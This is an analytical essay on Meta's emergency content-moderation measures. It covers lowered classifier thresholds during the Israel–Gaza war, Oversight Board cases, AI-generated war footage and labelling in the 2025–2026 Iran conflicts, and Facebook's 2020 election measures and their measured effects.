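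It is less certain that the lower threshold caused this error. The Board says only that it may have made matters worse. Meta rejected the appeal because the video's score was high, so the video might well have exceeded the old threshold too. Restoring that threshold also would not have fixed problems with the rule and with Meta's software. The rule's stated purpose was to let people share graphic images to condemn abuses, but it required reviewers to remove any video with visible organs outside a medical setting. The software didn't appear able to put a warning screen on such a video instead of deleting it, and the Board doubted that the software could pass the video to a reviewer.

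### The hostage video

The Oversight Board decided a Facebook case, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, at the same time. About a week after the attack, a user posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike. The caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of October 7. Meta had already put the video in a matching bank, and its systems removed the post without applying a strike.

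In this case, the software worked as Meta intended. The company's rules banned any image showing the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even if it was shared to condemn the attack. Meta enforced this rule strictly at first, to protect the hostages' dignity and because Hamas supporters could use the videos to celebrate the attack.

But people's reasons for sharing the videos were changing. Within the first week, hostages' families began posting them to campaign for the hostages' release, and the woman's family used this one. From about October 16, the Israeli government was showing compilations to journalists, and in the following weeks some people denied that the atrocities had happened. This was an unusually clear case of concept drift. A video that captors had posted as propaganda could also be a relative's plea for help, but its digital fingerprint was identical, so matching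 couldn't separate the two uses.

Meta noticed the change but was slow to act on it. Around October 20 it began to allow hostage videos with a warning screen, but only from accounts in its cross-check programme, which guarantees selected users an extra human review. It worried that it might not have enough reviewers to let everyone post them. On November 16 it extended the exception to all accounts, but only for new posts, and it didn't tell the public until December 5. The extension therefore didn't cover this user's post from mid-October, which Meta restored after the Board identified the case.

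The Board accepted in principle that Meta could introduce the exception gradually, because Meta could then test it on a small scale. But the Board objected to using cross-check to do this, because Meta had described the programme as a way to prevent mistakes and was now using it to give selected accounts a more permissive rule.

### How long the lower thresholds lasted

Meta called the lower thresholds temporary, but it still hadn't returned them to their earlier levels on December 11, 2023, more than nine weeks after the attack.

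Meta later ended the lower thresholds, but no published statement gives a date. In December 2024, Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war. Meta (2025), in its human rights report for 2024, also says that it discontinued the temporary product changes of 2023. Its report for the previous year had included the thresholds among those changes. The lower thresholds therefore ended between mid-December 2023 and December 2024, after at least two months and possibly more than a year.

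The lower thresholds may have outlasted part of the reason for them. Meta had decided by November 16 that it had enough reviewers to allow hostage videos from everyone, yet the thresholds were still low 25 days later. Restoring them would have involved a different amount of work from allowing the videos, so this doesn't prove that Meta could have done it in November. But Meta hadn't told the public what conditions had to be met before it would restore them. The Board made a similar complaint about the hostage exception, saying that nobody outside the company knew what conditions would end it.

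### A classifier for Arabic and none for Hebrew

Lowering a threshold "in all languages" affects only languages where a classifier is running. The fighting in May 2021 had already exposed a gap between moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Afterward, the Oversight Board called for an independent review of Facebook's moderation in both languages, and Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy.

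In September 2022, BSR reported that Meta had over-enforced its rules in Arabic and under-enforced them in Hebrew, according to Ortutay's *Facebook violated rights of Palestinian users, report finds*. Meta's systems flagged Arabic content at a "significantly higher" rate. *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, attributes part of the difference to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Arabic speakers were therefore subject to the classifier's false positives, while abuse in Hebrew was more likely to stay up. BSR didn't find that Meta had intended this, and a gap in coverage can produce such a difference by accident.

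According to Shtaya, Meta built a Hebrew classifier in response and reported in September 2023 that the work was complete. Soon after October 7, Meta admitted internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data. So cutting the threshold from 80% to 40% in Israel may have done little about hostile Hebrew comments, unless some other system was scoring them. The lower threshold could still have hidden more Arabic comments, including those by Arabic speakers in Israel.

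The missing classifier also casts doubt on Meta's reason for the 25% threshold, which was that its results in the Palestinian territories were worse than elsewhere. Published accounts don't explain how Meta measured those results. If it counted the hostile comments that its classifiers detected, it would have missed many in Hebrew, and comments in Israel would have seemed less hostile than they were.

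The Guardian also saw documents showing that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for enforcement in Hebrew, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta replied that it had several ways to check accuracy, including evaluations by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. In October 2024, ARTICLE 19 and 11 other civil society groups still criticised Meta for failing to adequately moderate hostile speech in Hebrew (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024).

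Meta (2024) reported in a September progress update that it had increased its Hebrew moderation resources after the attack. Arabic reviewing improved only after the first surge of the war had passed. The old system treated Arabic as a single language and sent posts to any available Arabic moderator, who might not know the dialect. In November 2024, 13 months after the attack and more than two years after BSR's report, Meta launched a system that recognises the dialect and favours reviewers likely to understand it. Meta says this led to more reviews and fewer mistakes for Sudan.

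In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented by June 2025. That count includes some recommendations that Meta had agreed to implement only in part, because it marks an item complete once it has done what it promised.

### What 1,050 complaints can prove

The largest collection of alleged mistakes comes from Human Rights Watch (2023), which reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries in October and November 2023. The cases included deleted posts, suspended accounts, restrictions on features such as live video, and "shadow banning", in which a platform makes someone's posts less visible without telling them. In more than 300 cases, people couldn't appeal because the appeal mechanism malfunctioned.

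Human Rights Watch found the cases by publicly asking people to email evidence. People who believed that Meta had wronged them had a reason to write that people whose posts stayed up lacked. Those who had never heard of the organisation couldn't take part. Dozens of users also said they couldn't share, like or comment on the appeal, which Meta's systems had flagged as spam.

These 1,050 cases can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many posts they came from or how many other mistakes went unreported. A thousand mistakes would be a tiny share of the 2.2 million items that Meta acted on in nine days, but the same number of reports could just as easily come from a period with hundreds of thousands of mistakes. Human Rights Watch says the cases are not necessarily representative.

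The collection can't measure a difference in how Meta treated the two sides either. It contained 1,049 cases of suppressed support for Palestine and one removal of content supporting Israel, according to a Canadian parliamentary committee record on openparliament.ca. The ratio depends on who saw the request and chose to answer it as well as on what Meta did. The cases are much better evidence of the kinds of failure that occurred. For instance, several hundred independent reports of broken appeals make it hard to believe that appeals were working normally.

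The BBC compared engagement (comments, reactions and shares) on the Facebook pages of news organisations in the year before October 7 and the year after. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets and rose by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli ones. It rose by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere, so a general problem with Arabic is unlikely to explain the fall for Palestinian outlets.

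Meta answered that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and denied deliberately suppressing anyone. The war itself may also have reduced the Palestinian outlets' audience, for example by disrupting internet access in Gaza. The BBC's comparison is good evidence that something happened to these pages in particular. It can't separate the effect of lower removal thresholds from the effect of Meta's limits on recommendations.

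### When the Oversight Board accepts emergency measures

Meta argues for lower thresholds because a missed post can do more harm in a crisis. Some of the groups involved, including Hamas, were under US sanctions, which Meta says made it harder to balance safety and free expression. It concedes that lower thresholds can "inadvertently limit discussion of critical world events", so it says it tries to keep such measures short and proportionate to the risk.

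The Board agreed with much of this. It accepted that a crisis can require exceptional temporary measures and that safety may sometimes justify tighter restrictions on expression. It also approved of the initial ban on hostage videos. During the first week, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, were broadcasting such videos, and many people feared that executions would follow. Spreading the videos could increase the threat to the hostages, whom the Geneva Conventions protect from humiliation and "public curiosity".

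By the time of the Al-Shifa video, the Board saw a different situation, in which nobody was broadcasting their own atrocities. Journalists had little access to Gaza, and internet connections there were unreliable, so footage from residents was especially valuable. The Board held that safety concerns did not justify erring on the side of removing graphic posts that documented or condemned possible war crimes. Such removals could deprive people in Gaza of information they needed to stay safe. Withholding a strike protects the user's account but does not let others see the deleted video.

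This distinction is sound but would be hard to apply with software, because footage of a wounded child looks the same whether someone posts it to mourn or to gloat. The caption helps, but judging it takes a reviewer who understands the language and the conflict, and such reviewers were scarce. A warning screen avoids part of the problem because, like demotion, it does less damage than deletion when the classifier is wrong. Meta could therefore apply one to doubtful graphic videos at a lower classifier score. The Board expected Meta to be ready to use warning screens quickly in such conflicts.

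Meta excluded both restored posts from recommendations, as it does with other posts behind warning screens. The Board called this disproportionate because the posts were already limited to adults and raised awareness of the conflict. Meta said there would be no further updates on the Al-Shifa case because the Board had made no formal recommendations. For the same reason, the Board's criticism didn't oblige Meta to restore its thresholds. A five-member panel had decided both cases in 12 days, without the outside consultation that usually precedes a decision.

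### How to tell whether the lower thresholds prevented harm

Lowering the threshold affected only the posts that scored between the new threshold and the old one, since Meta would have removed higher-scoring posts anyway. To judge the change, Meta would need to know how many of these posts broke the rules. It could draw a random sample from each language and policy area and have people who know the dialect label the posts without seeing the scores. It would also need to estimate how many people would have seen the violating posts before a reviewer reached them, because automatic removal achieves little if a reviewer would have deleted the post ten minutes later.

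In March 2024 Warren's office asked Meta to list every threshold change it had made for a particular country or territory in the past five years, with the dates, language, level and reason for each, and the number of posts affected. It also asked for figures on removals, appeals and response times, separately for Arabic and English posts from Palestine and for Hebrew and English posts from Israel. This data would help a lot in working out whom the changes burdened, but it wouldn't help much in estimating the harm they prevented, because it wouldn't show what the removed posts would have done if they had stayed up.

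That requires comparing the removed posts with similar content that Meta left alone. The best way to do this is for Meta to leave up a random share of the posts between the two thresholds and measure how many people see them and how hostile the replies become. Meta couldn't defend leaving up credible threats, but it could defend leaving up mild insults, or news footage behind a warning screen.

Meta's existing records might also show whether hiding comments reduced hostility. Palestinian comments that scored 26% and those that scored 24% were probably much alike, but Instagram hid only the first group. If conversations were less hostile after the comments that scored 26%, hiding probably helped. The result would apply only to comments near the threshold, so it couldn't justify the whole reduction from 80%.

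Comparing the Palestinian territories, where the threshold was 25%, with Egypt, where it was 40%, would be weaker because Egypt wasn't at war. Meta also made other changes at the same time, including a new default that let only friends and established followers comment on new public Facebook posts by people in the region (Morris, 2023, *Facebook is changing its comment settings*). Any overall fall in hostile comments on Facebook could be due to that setting.

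Offline harm is much harder to trace, because an attack during a war has many possible causes. Some basic data on harm on the platform is also missing. BSR had recommended that Meta track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic content. Meta tested one method but dropped the work by mid-2025, citing limited resources. No one can tell from Meta's overall prevalence figures for hate speech whether antisemitic or Islamophobic content became rarer while the thresholds were low.

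## More flagged content than anyone can check: AI-generated war footage in 2025 and 2026

Lowering a classifier's threshold helps only with posts it would otherwise have missed. In June 2025, one of Meta's classifiers flagged a fake war video the day it was posted, but nobody checked the video, so it still got more than 700,000 views.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israeli cities before a ceasefire on June 24. On June 15, at about the time missiles were falling on Haifa in northern Israel, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of wrecked buildings and smoke, overlaid with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the page presented itself as a news source, but the person posting was in the Philippines. The caption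 mixed headlines about the war with unrelated ones about wildfires. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene, and several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated.

Meta's misinformation classifier queued the video for independent fact-checkers the same day, but they never reviewed it. This wasn't unusual, because Meta flags far more possible misinformation than fact-checkers can check. Six users also reported the video, nine times in all, but Meta's systems never ranked it high enough for a person to look at it. One of the six eventually appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts". Nothing in the complaint suggested that the user knew the video was fake, so a reviewer who read it might have checked the video against the wrong rule.

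### Why nobody labelled or removed the video

Meta had four ways to act on a video like this, and each needed someone or something to set it off.

| Measure | What had to happen first | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Info" label | Software finds a marker in the file, or the user discloses the use of AI | Tells viewers that AI was involved |
| "High Risk AI" label | Meta's in-house policy staff review the post | Stronger label, and a pop-up for people who reshare the post |
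| "False" rating | A fact-checker rates the post or a near-identical copy | Label and reduced distribution |
| Removal as harmful misinformation | An outside partner warns Meta of imminent harm | Deletion |

Many AI generators write a marker into a file's metadata, the hidden information stored with the file. Meta could automatically read these markers only in still images. For video and audio, it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, and a page pretending to broadcast live from Haifa would not have disclosed this.

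The "High Risk AI" label is for realistic AI-made content that could seriously mislead the public about something important. Nobody passed the Haifa video to the staff who could apply the label, and they first examined it after the Board took up the case. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) announced the case on November 18, five months after the war. The staff decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. That was probably true of this post by November, but the Board had found several unlabelled versions of the video still circulating weeks after the war.

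Fact-checkers at the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) rated a very similar video as false, and the frames they published are identical to frames in the Facebook post. Meta extends such ratings only to identical and near-identical copies, so the added text may have prevented a match. Strict matching keeps the false rating off posts that debunk the footage, but Meta could still use looser matches to move posts to the front of the review queue, or to reduce their reach until someone has checked them.

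Flagged content had gone unreviewed before. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a doctored protest video that about 100,000 people saw. Meta's systems flagged it, reduced its visibility outside the US and queued it for fact-checkers. The fact-checkers had already rated similar videos as false, but they never reviewed this one because there were too many posts.

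Meta removes misinformation only when outside experts judge that it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. It told the Board that the video didn't break this rule, partly because no partner had flagged it. The Board agreed that the video should have stayed up, but only after making its own assessment of whether the video could provoke violence, which Meta had not offered. Many partner organisations have told the Board that Meta has become less responsive to them, partly because of staff cuts. If some have stopped sending warnings, Meta can't treat the lack of a warning as evidence that a post is safe.

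### When fact-checkers can keep up

Fact-checking can be quick when a crisis produces one simple false claim. After a teenager murdered three girls in the English town of Southport in July 2024, posts spread a false name for the attacker and helped set off a week of anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant riots. Police disputed the rumours the next day. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), fact-checkers then rated several posts containing the name as false, and Meta says it reduced the posts' visibility within hours after they appeared.

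A fact-checker can compare a name with a police statement in a minute, but checking whether a video really shows Haifa takes much longer, and people can make many more videos in the meantime. During the 2025 war, Meta declared the conflict a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. Fact-checkers had published several fact-checks about the conflict by the ceasefire. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran.

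The size of the queue isn't public, so it's hard to say how many more fact-checkers would be enough. Even the Board didn't know what share of the false posts about the UK riots had been reviewed.

### How Meta declares a crisis

The Crisis Policy Protocol dates from 2021, when the Oversight Board ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and asked the company for a crisis policy that would limit its discretion and make it review its decisions within a fixed time. Meta consulted more than 50 outside experts and discussed the protocol at a policy forum in January 2022. Meta's *Violence in Ethiopia* (2023) calls the protocol a framework for using existing measures rather than a policy, which is why Meta declined to publish it as one. Meta has released slides and a summary, so outsiders know roughly what it can do in a crisis but not what would oblige it to act.

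Meta has a list of conditions that may lead it to activate the protocol. Its operations staff use a separate Crisis Assessment Framework, updated in the summer of 2024. According to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2025), these staff consider whether user reports have increased, whether the usual tools can track the new content, and whether ordinary enforcement is accurate and fast enough. Their assessment nearly always matches the decision under the protocol.

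Once Meta has declared a crisis, it can add temporary rules. During the UK riots, it removed any call to bring weapons to any location in the country. It can also bring specialists together in an operations centre, which collects regional data to train classifiers. In high-risk events more generally, Meta may restrict product features, limit how many messages people can send or show posts to fewer people. In a case about Syria, the Oversight Board suggested other options, such as suspending strikes against accounts.

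The UK riots began on July 30, 2024, but Meta didn't designate the country a Temporary High-Risk Location until August 6, the day before they ended. The Oversight Board called this too late and asked Meta to set core criteria that would immediately activate its crisis protocol. In June 2025, Meta was still assessing whether that was feasible.

Meta had designated Israel since October 7, 2023, and it designated Iran as soon as the Israel–Iran war began. But these timely designations didn't change its automated moderation, so the Haifa video went through the same models and thresholds as it would have in peacetime.

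### Restraint or inaction?

Leaving the thresholds alone was defensible. The classifier had already flagged the Haifa video, so lowering them would only have added less likely violations to a queue that fact-checkers already couldn't finish. The Board had also criticized Meta's lower thresholds in 2023. The published decision doesn't give this as Meta's reason, though, so the restraint may have been accidental.

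What Meta did after the classifier flagged the video is harder to defend. Its own staff could have looked at the most-viewed videos that fact-checkers hadn't reached. One person can glance at hundreds of short videos in a day, and the white birds might have made a reviewer suspicious. Meta could also have reduced the reach of flagged war videos until somebody had checked them. Some of its systems do this outside the US, depending on the country and language. If one of them did so here, it seems to have had little effect, since the video still got 700,000 views.

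On balance, this looks like inaction. Meta could reasonably argue that moderators had more urgent work in a war, such as credible threats, and that might excuse the nine unanswered user reports. It doesn't explain the fact-checkers' queue, because fact-checkers don't handle threats.

A label alone might not have changed much either. Meta's AI labels don't reduce a post's distribution, although the pop-up may discourage some people from sharing it. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to demote such posts or stop recommending them during armed conflicts. Others were satisfied with a label, since the Board doesn't think misleading people is enough reason to restrict speech.

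### Judging the page instead of the video

Meta investigated the people running the page only after the Board asked about them. It then disabled three administrators' accounts. One administrator had misrepresented their identity, another had already had an account disabled, and the third had broken the spam rules by artificially increasing engagement. Disabling the accounts also removed the page and the Haifa video.

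Meta could make these decisions without knowing whether the video was real. Judging the footage requires examining it closely or finding out what happened in Haifa that day, then doing the same for the next video. Evidence about a page accumulates with every post, and one decision covers everything the page has published. Moderators can also see that a supposed news outlet fills its captions with unrelated hashtags without help from a fact-checker in Iran. Only Meta can see much of the evidence, such as links to disabled accounts, so neither fact-checkers nor users could have made the case themselves.

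The page's eligibility for Stars, a programme through which viewers pay creators, was another reason for suspicion because it gave the page's operators a financial motive to seek views. Meta could have suspended those payments while it investigated, which would have done less damage than removing the page if the suspicion had turned out to be wrong.

The case doesn't show how well this would work across Facebook. The Board had already pointed Meta to a suspicious page, and nobody has reported how many honest pages would look similar. An enthusiast running a small page might misuse hashtags and repost a fake in good faith. Removing one page also leaves copies of the fake elsewhere.

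X found a clearer pattern in March 2026, during the next war with Iran. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, as saying that one man in Pakistan was running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. He had renamed them all "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on February 27, within about a day of the first strikes. X could have detected the renaming without examining the videos, but took about four days to find him.

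### The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Fake videos soon showed captured American soldiers, burning US embassies and an Israeli city in ruins. *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* (Ward, 2026) attributes the false material both to states and to individuals seeking clicks and revenue. Many fakes still didn't involve AI and instead reused footage from Ukraine or video games.

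Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) provides the best measurement of AI's share of flagged content, using data from Community Notes, X's system that lets volunteers add context to posts. It counts more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI since the start of the war. Such notes made up 7–8% of all notes over two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election.

These figures, including the 7–8%, measure what people suspected, not how much war footage was AI-generated. Some volunteers will have labelled real footage as AI-generated. The search terms also included "bot" and "palm" (the name of an older Google model), so some of the notes were probably about something else, but the increase is too large for this to explain all of it.

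Other users can see a note only if enough volunteers rate it helpful, and the share of notes rated helpful fell over the same longer period. X can't decide how many volunteers turn up or what they work on, whereas a company can move its own reviewers to a crisis. A note also needs support from people who usually disagree, which may be hard to get in a war. The Board cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on 1,060 posts during the UK riots from five accounts that spread false information. Only one of the posts had a note. Not all of them were necessarily false, but the accounts had more than 430 million views.

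Meta has been replacing fact-checkers with a similar system, starting in the US. In March 2026 the Board warned that this system may not work as the main defence against misinformation and that it poses particular risks during elections and conflicts, according to MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026).

X also tried to make fakes less profitable. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) reports that from March 3, paid creators who posted AI videos of armed conflict without labeling them would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. X relies on Community Notes and metadata to find these videos, but users can remove metadata, and notes approved by volunteers are rare.

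Nearly two weeks later, *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026), an AFP report published by Arab News, found many fakes still spreading. One paid account ignored Bier's request to label a video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, which passed two million views. X didn't answer when AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments. UNB reported that TikTok and Meta didn't respond when BBC Verify asked whether they would introduce a similar rule. Without figures from X, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rule reduced the number of fakes.

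### Real footage dismissed as fake

Once people know that AI can fabricate a convincing video, they can dismiss a real one as AI-generated. Researchers call the advantage this gives liars the liar's dividend. EDMO's *The first AI war* describes how, in June 2025, people dismissed authentic photos of the first Israeli strikes as AI-generated, including one of a corpse in rubble in Tehran. The wave of actual AI-generated footage followed within 24 hours, after Iran had fired back.

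US strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026, killing about 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren, according to Iranian authorities. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) recounts how some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic. The accusation was easier to believe because the Iranian state had spent years dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

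Such doubts can put people in danger. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the 2025 war, many Iranians suspected the government of exaggerating the death toll, and others didn't trust Israel's evacuation warnings. Fake emergency alerts circulated alongside real ones, so someone in Tehran could be wrong to ignore a message or to obey it.

The Oversight Board saw people pass off fabricated material as real, and dismiss real material as fabricated, when US forces captured Venezuela's president and during mass protests in Iran. It gives no figures for either problem. The Board also describes a video of an attack on Tehran's Evin Prison that Israel's foreign minister shared in June 2025. Israel really had attacked the prison, but forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated. Rating it "false" could have led people to think that the attack never happened.

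Chatbots have misidentified both real and AI-generated material. X's chatbot, Grok, labelled real videos of the Israeli prime minister as deepfakes, which Brookings says fuelled rumours about where he was. AFP found that Grok also described AI-generated images of the war as real.

A platform that labelled videos with an AI detector would make similar mistakes. If 10% of war videos are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, then out of every 1,000 videos it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45. A third of its labels would be on authentic footage. An "AI" label on the Minab photograph would have given the platform's backing to people denying the deaths. This is a good reason to have a person confirm a detector's result before labelling evidence of an atrocity, even though platforms are short of reviewers in a crisis.

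### How often platforms label AI content

Checking metadata is much less likely than using a detector to get a real picture labelled as AI-generated, because cameras don't normally mark their pictures that way. But it misses a lot of AI-generated content. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

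A second audit in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

Labelling depended heavily on which tool had made the content. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), an article from a body that sets metadata standards for the news industry. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Platforms could fix part of the problem by reading each other's markers.

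These audits probably overstate how well labels work in a war. They used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, but a propagandist can choose a tool that adds no marker or remove the marker before posting. A missing label is therefore almost no evidence that a war video is real. Detection tools that don't depend on platforms' labels can also fail. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six and fooled five of them.

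### Meta's response to the Board

The Board made seven recommendations in March 2026, and Meta answered them on May 8. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, summarises the answers in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (2026). Meta refused to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. It considered three recommendations partly implemented, and said it was exploring better detection tools, watermarks and provenance information (records of where a file came from). It was still assessing two others, on using the "High Risk" labels more often and on explaining the penalties for not disclosing AI. Mansour notes that Meta has been assessing a few earlier recommendations for more than two years.

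Meta said it was already following the remaining recommendation, not to rely solely on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation. Its experts prepare lists of "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims" before critical events, so that reviewers can act on them without waiting for a warning. Mansour objects that this works only for crises Meta can predict. The lists also wouldn't have led Meta to remove the Haifa video, because they support a rule against misinformation that could cause imminent harm, and the Board had agreed that the video didn't break that rule.

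Better labelling would have made more difference in this case. The Oversight Board asked Meta to report how many "High Risk" labels it applied in each quarter of 2026, but didn't insist on a count of posts that went unlabelled, so a rise in labels would be as hard to interpret as a rise in removals. The Board also asked for data on how detection tools performed before and after any improvement, which is more useful because it would be broken down by language, country and whether the Crisis Policy Protocol was active.

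## Temporary emergency measures around elections

Meta could have slowed the spread of the Haifa video even though nobody had time to check it. A platform can limit how far posts travel without anyone deciding whether they break a rule, which helps when reviewers can't keep up. Facebook prepared 63 measures of roughly this kind for the US presidential election of November 3, 2020. Leaked documents and a congressional investigation have since revealed much about how it used them.

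### Slowing posts without judging them

Platforms normally demote a post once a classifier's score for it passes a threshold. In October 2020 Facebook added "proportional demotion", which had no threshold. According to a draft staff report (2023) of the January 6th Committee, the House committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook demoted a post by 5% if a classifier gave it a 5% chance of breaking the rules. By the same logic, a post with a 60% chance would be demoted by 60%, though it would not be demoted at all under an 80% threshold. Proportional demotion slightly reduces the audience of many harmless posts, but it doesn't remove posts or give users strikes.

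Other measures did not depend on what people wrote. From October 4, Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, because its software was bad at recognising dangerous new groups. From October 20, it stopped recommending political groups of any age. It also limited each person to 100 invitations a day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. A "virality circuit breaker" slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites that might contain misinformation.

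A rule that keeps new groups out of recommendations still works when people adopt new slang, and nobody has to label examples first. But it applies to every new group, so it excludes one for neighbours offering lifts to the polling station as well as one for a militia.

Limits on resharing can also have unexpected results. When Twitter put a warning over some of Donald Trump's tweets in 2020, it blocked likes and ordinary retweets of them but still allowed retweets with a comment, which people had mostly used to disagree. Later analysis found that after the restriction, people quickly began using retweets with a comment to show support.

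Emergency measures are much easier to prepare when the date is known. Facebook started more than a year ahead and could introduce measures in steps, raising some from 25% to full strength over about a week. Twitter could assign the most staff to election week. That week, more than 80% of the views of tweets it covered with a warning came after the warning was in place, compared with about half across the whole election period. Twitter then moved those staff to other work.

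### What Facebook switched off in December

Incitement to violence on Facebook rose by as much as 45% on some metrics after the vote, and the company added more emergency measures. By early December, its incitement metrics had returned to their earlier levels, and it began switching measures off. The committee's draft gives dates for some of the measures.

| Measure | On | Off | Restored after the Capitol attack |
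|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations for groups under 21 days old | October 4 | Stayed on | |
| Demotion in proportion to a post's score | October 20–29 | December 3 | January 6 to late January |
| Comment freeze in groups with a lot of hate and incitement | October 21 | December 1 | January 6–29 |
| Demotion of posts with keywords for election-fraud claims | November 5 | November 30 | January 6–30, for new false claims |
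| Demotion of people who repeatedly shared false posts | November 5 | December 3 | January 14–29 |
| Demotion of low-quality news sources | November 7 | December 10 | January 13 to February 16 |

The draft counts at least 34 of the 63 measures as withdrawn after December 8. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) puts the number at up to 22, based on an internal spreadsheet. The two documents may count measures differently.

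The comment freeze was one of three measures that Facebook switched off too early by mistake. Staff noticed the error on December 8, but the company decided to leave the measures off because outsiders probably wouldn't notice. A separate system for deleting or restricting high-profile posts that broke the rules had failed in early November, and engineers didn't realise until mid-January. By then it had let through 3,100 highly viral posts, according to Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*.

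Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked many of the documents, said that Facebook withdrew the measures because it put growth ahead of safety. The committee's investigators, writing in Just Security, found little direct evidence of this motive. They concluded that proposals for bold action met resistance more often for political reasons than financial ones. Facebook's leaders had long worried that stricter rules would fall mainly on right-wing outlets and anger Republicans.

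Another, less cynical explanation is that Facebook ended the temporary measures when the signals it tracked returned to normal, as Meta later recommended in its published good practice. But Facebook was tracking incitement, while the main threat came from claims that the election had been stolen, which didn't break its rules. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the team behind the measures, proposed a group to study those claims. According to Chakrabarti, Guy Rosen refused, saying that even studying the problem would "create momentum and expectation for action".

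Facebook also planned its emergency measures around the wrong date. In early December, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked it to keep them in place until Georgia's runoff election on January 5. Facebook refused because it reserved the measures for national events that could overwhelm its usual processes. Such an event was already scheduled for January 6, when Congress would meet to certify the presidential election result. On December 19, Trump announced a big protest in Washington for that day. Facebook set up a crisis team the day before the protest and started restoring the measures while police were still trying to secure the Capitol.

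### Did the measures reduce misinformation?

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between academics and Meta staff. It traced about a billion posts that US adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and the end of January 2021. It focused on the 12.1 million posts reshared at least 100 times, which drew more than half of all views. About 114,000 of these counted as misinformation because fact-checkers had rated them or matching content false.

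Views of this widely shared misinformation fell from about 50 million a day in early July to almost none just before the vote. They jumped the day after, fell again in the second half of November, and rose once more in December as Facebook withdrew its measures. The number of new false posts that spread widely grew about tenfold in early and mid-December. Political posts in general followed a similar but milder pattern.

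González-Bailón and colleagues think moderation is the simplest explanation. People normally talk more about politics as an election approaches, and false claims should become more common too, so something must have pushed them down to nearly zero. The argument is reasonable, but it is harder to tell whether the emergency measures caused the decline, because most of them started in October and the decline began in July. The researchers suspect that Facebook had been tightening its moderation all along, in ways it hasn't disclosed.

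The jump in misinformation on November 4 is also a problem, because the measures were already in force. Either they were badly matched to the new falsehoods or there were too many for Facebook to keep up with. The election that prompted Facebook to act also changed what people wanted to share, by giving rise to rumours about rigged vote counts. The return of misinformation in December is ambiguous for the same reason. Facebook was withdrawing its measures just as Trump was campaigning to overturn the result, and either could have caused it.

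Misinformation could also appear to fall from one month to another because fact-checkers rated fewer posts, even if people shared just as much of it.

If moderation was responsible, nobody outside Meta can tell which part of it worked. Facebook had changed so many things at once that "we can't really say which one of them mattered", David Lazer told Northeastern Global News. Meta refused to give its academic partners more detail about the measures, saying this could help people evade them, so the academics had to reconstruct the dates from the committee's draft, press reports and Horwitz's book. They treat all of January as a period of intense moderation, although by their own timeline Facebook did not start restoring measures until January 6.

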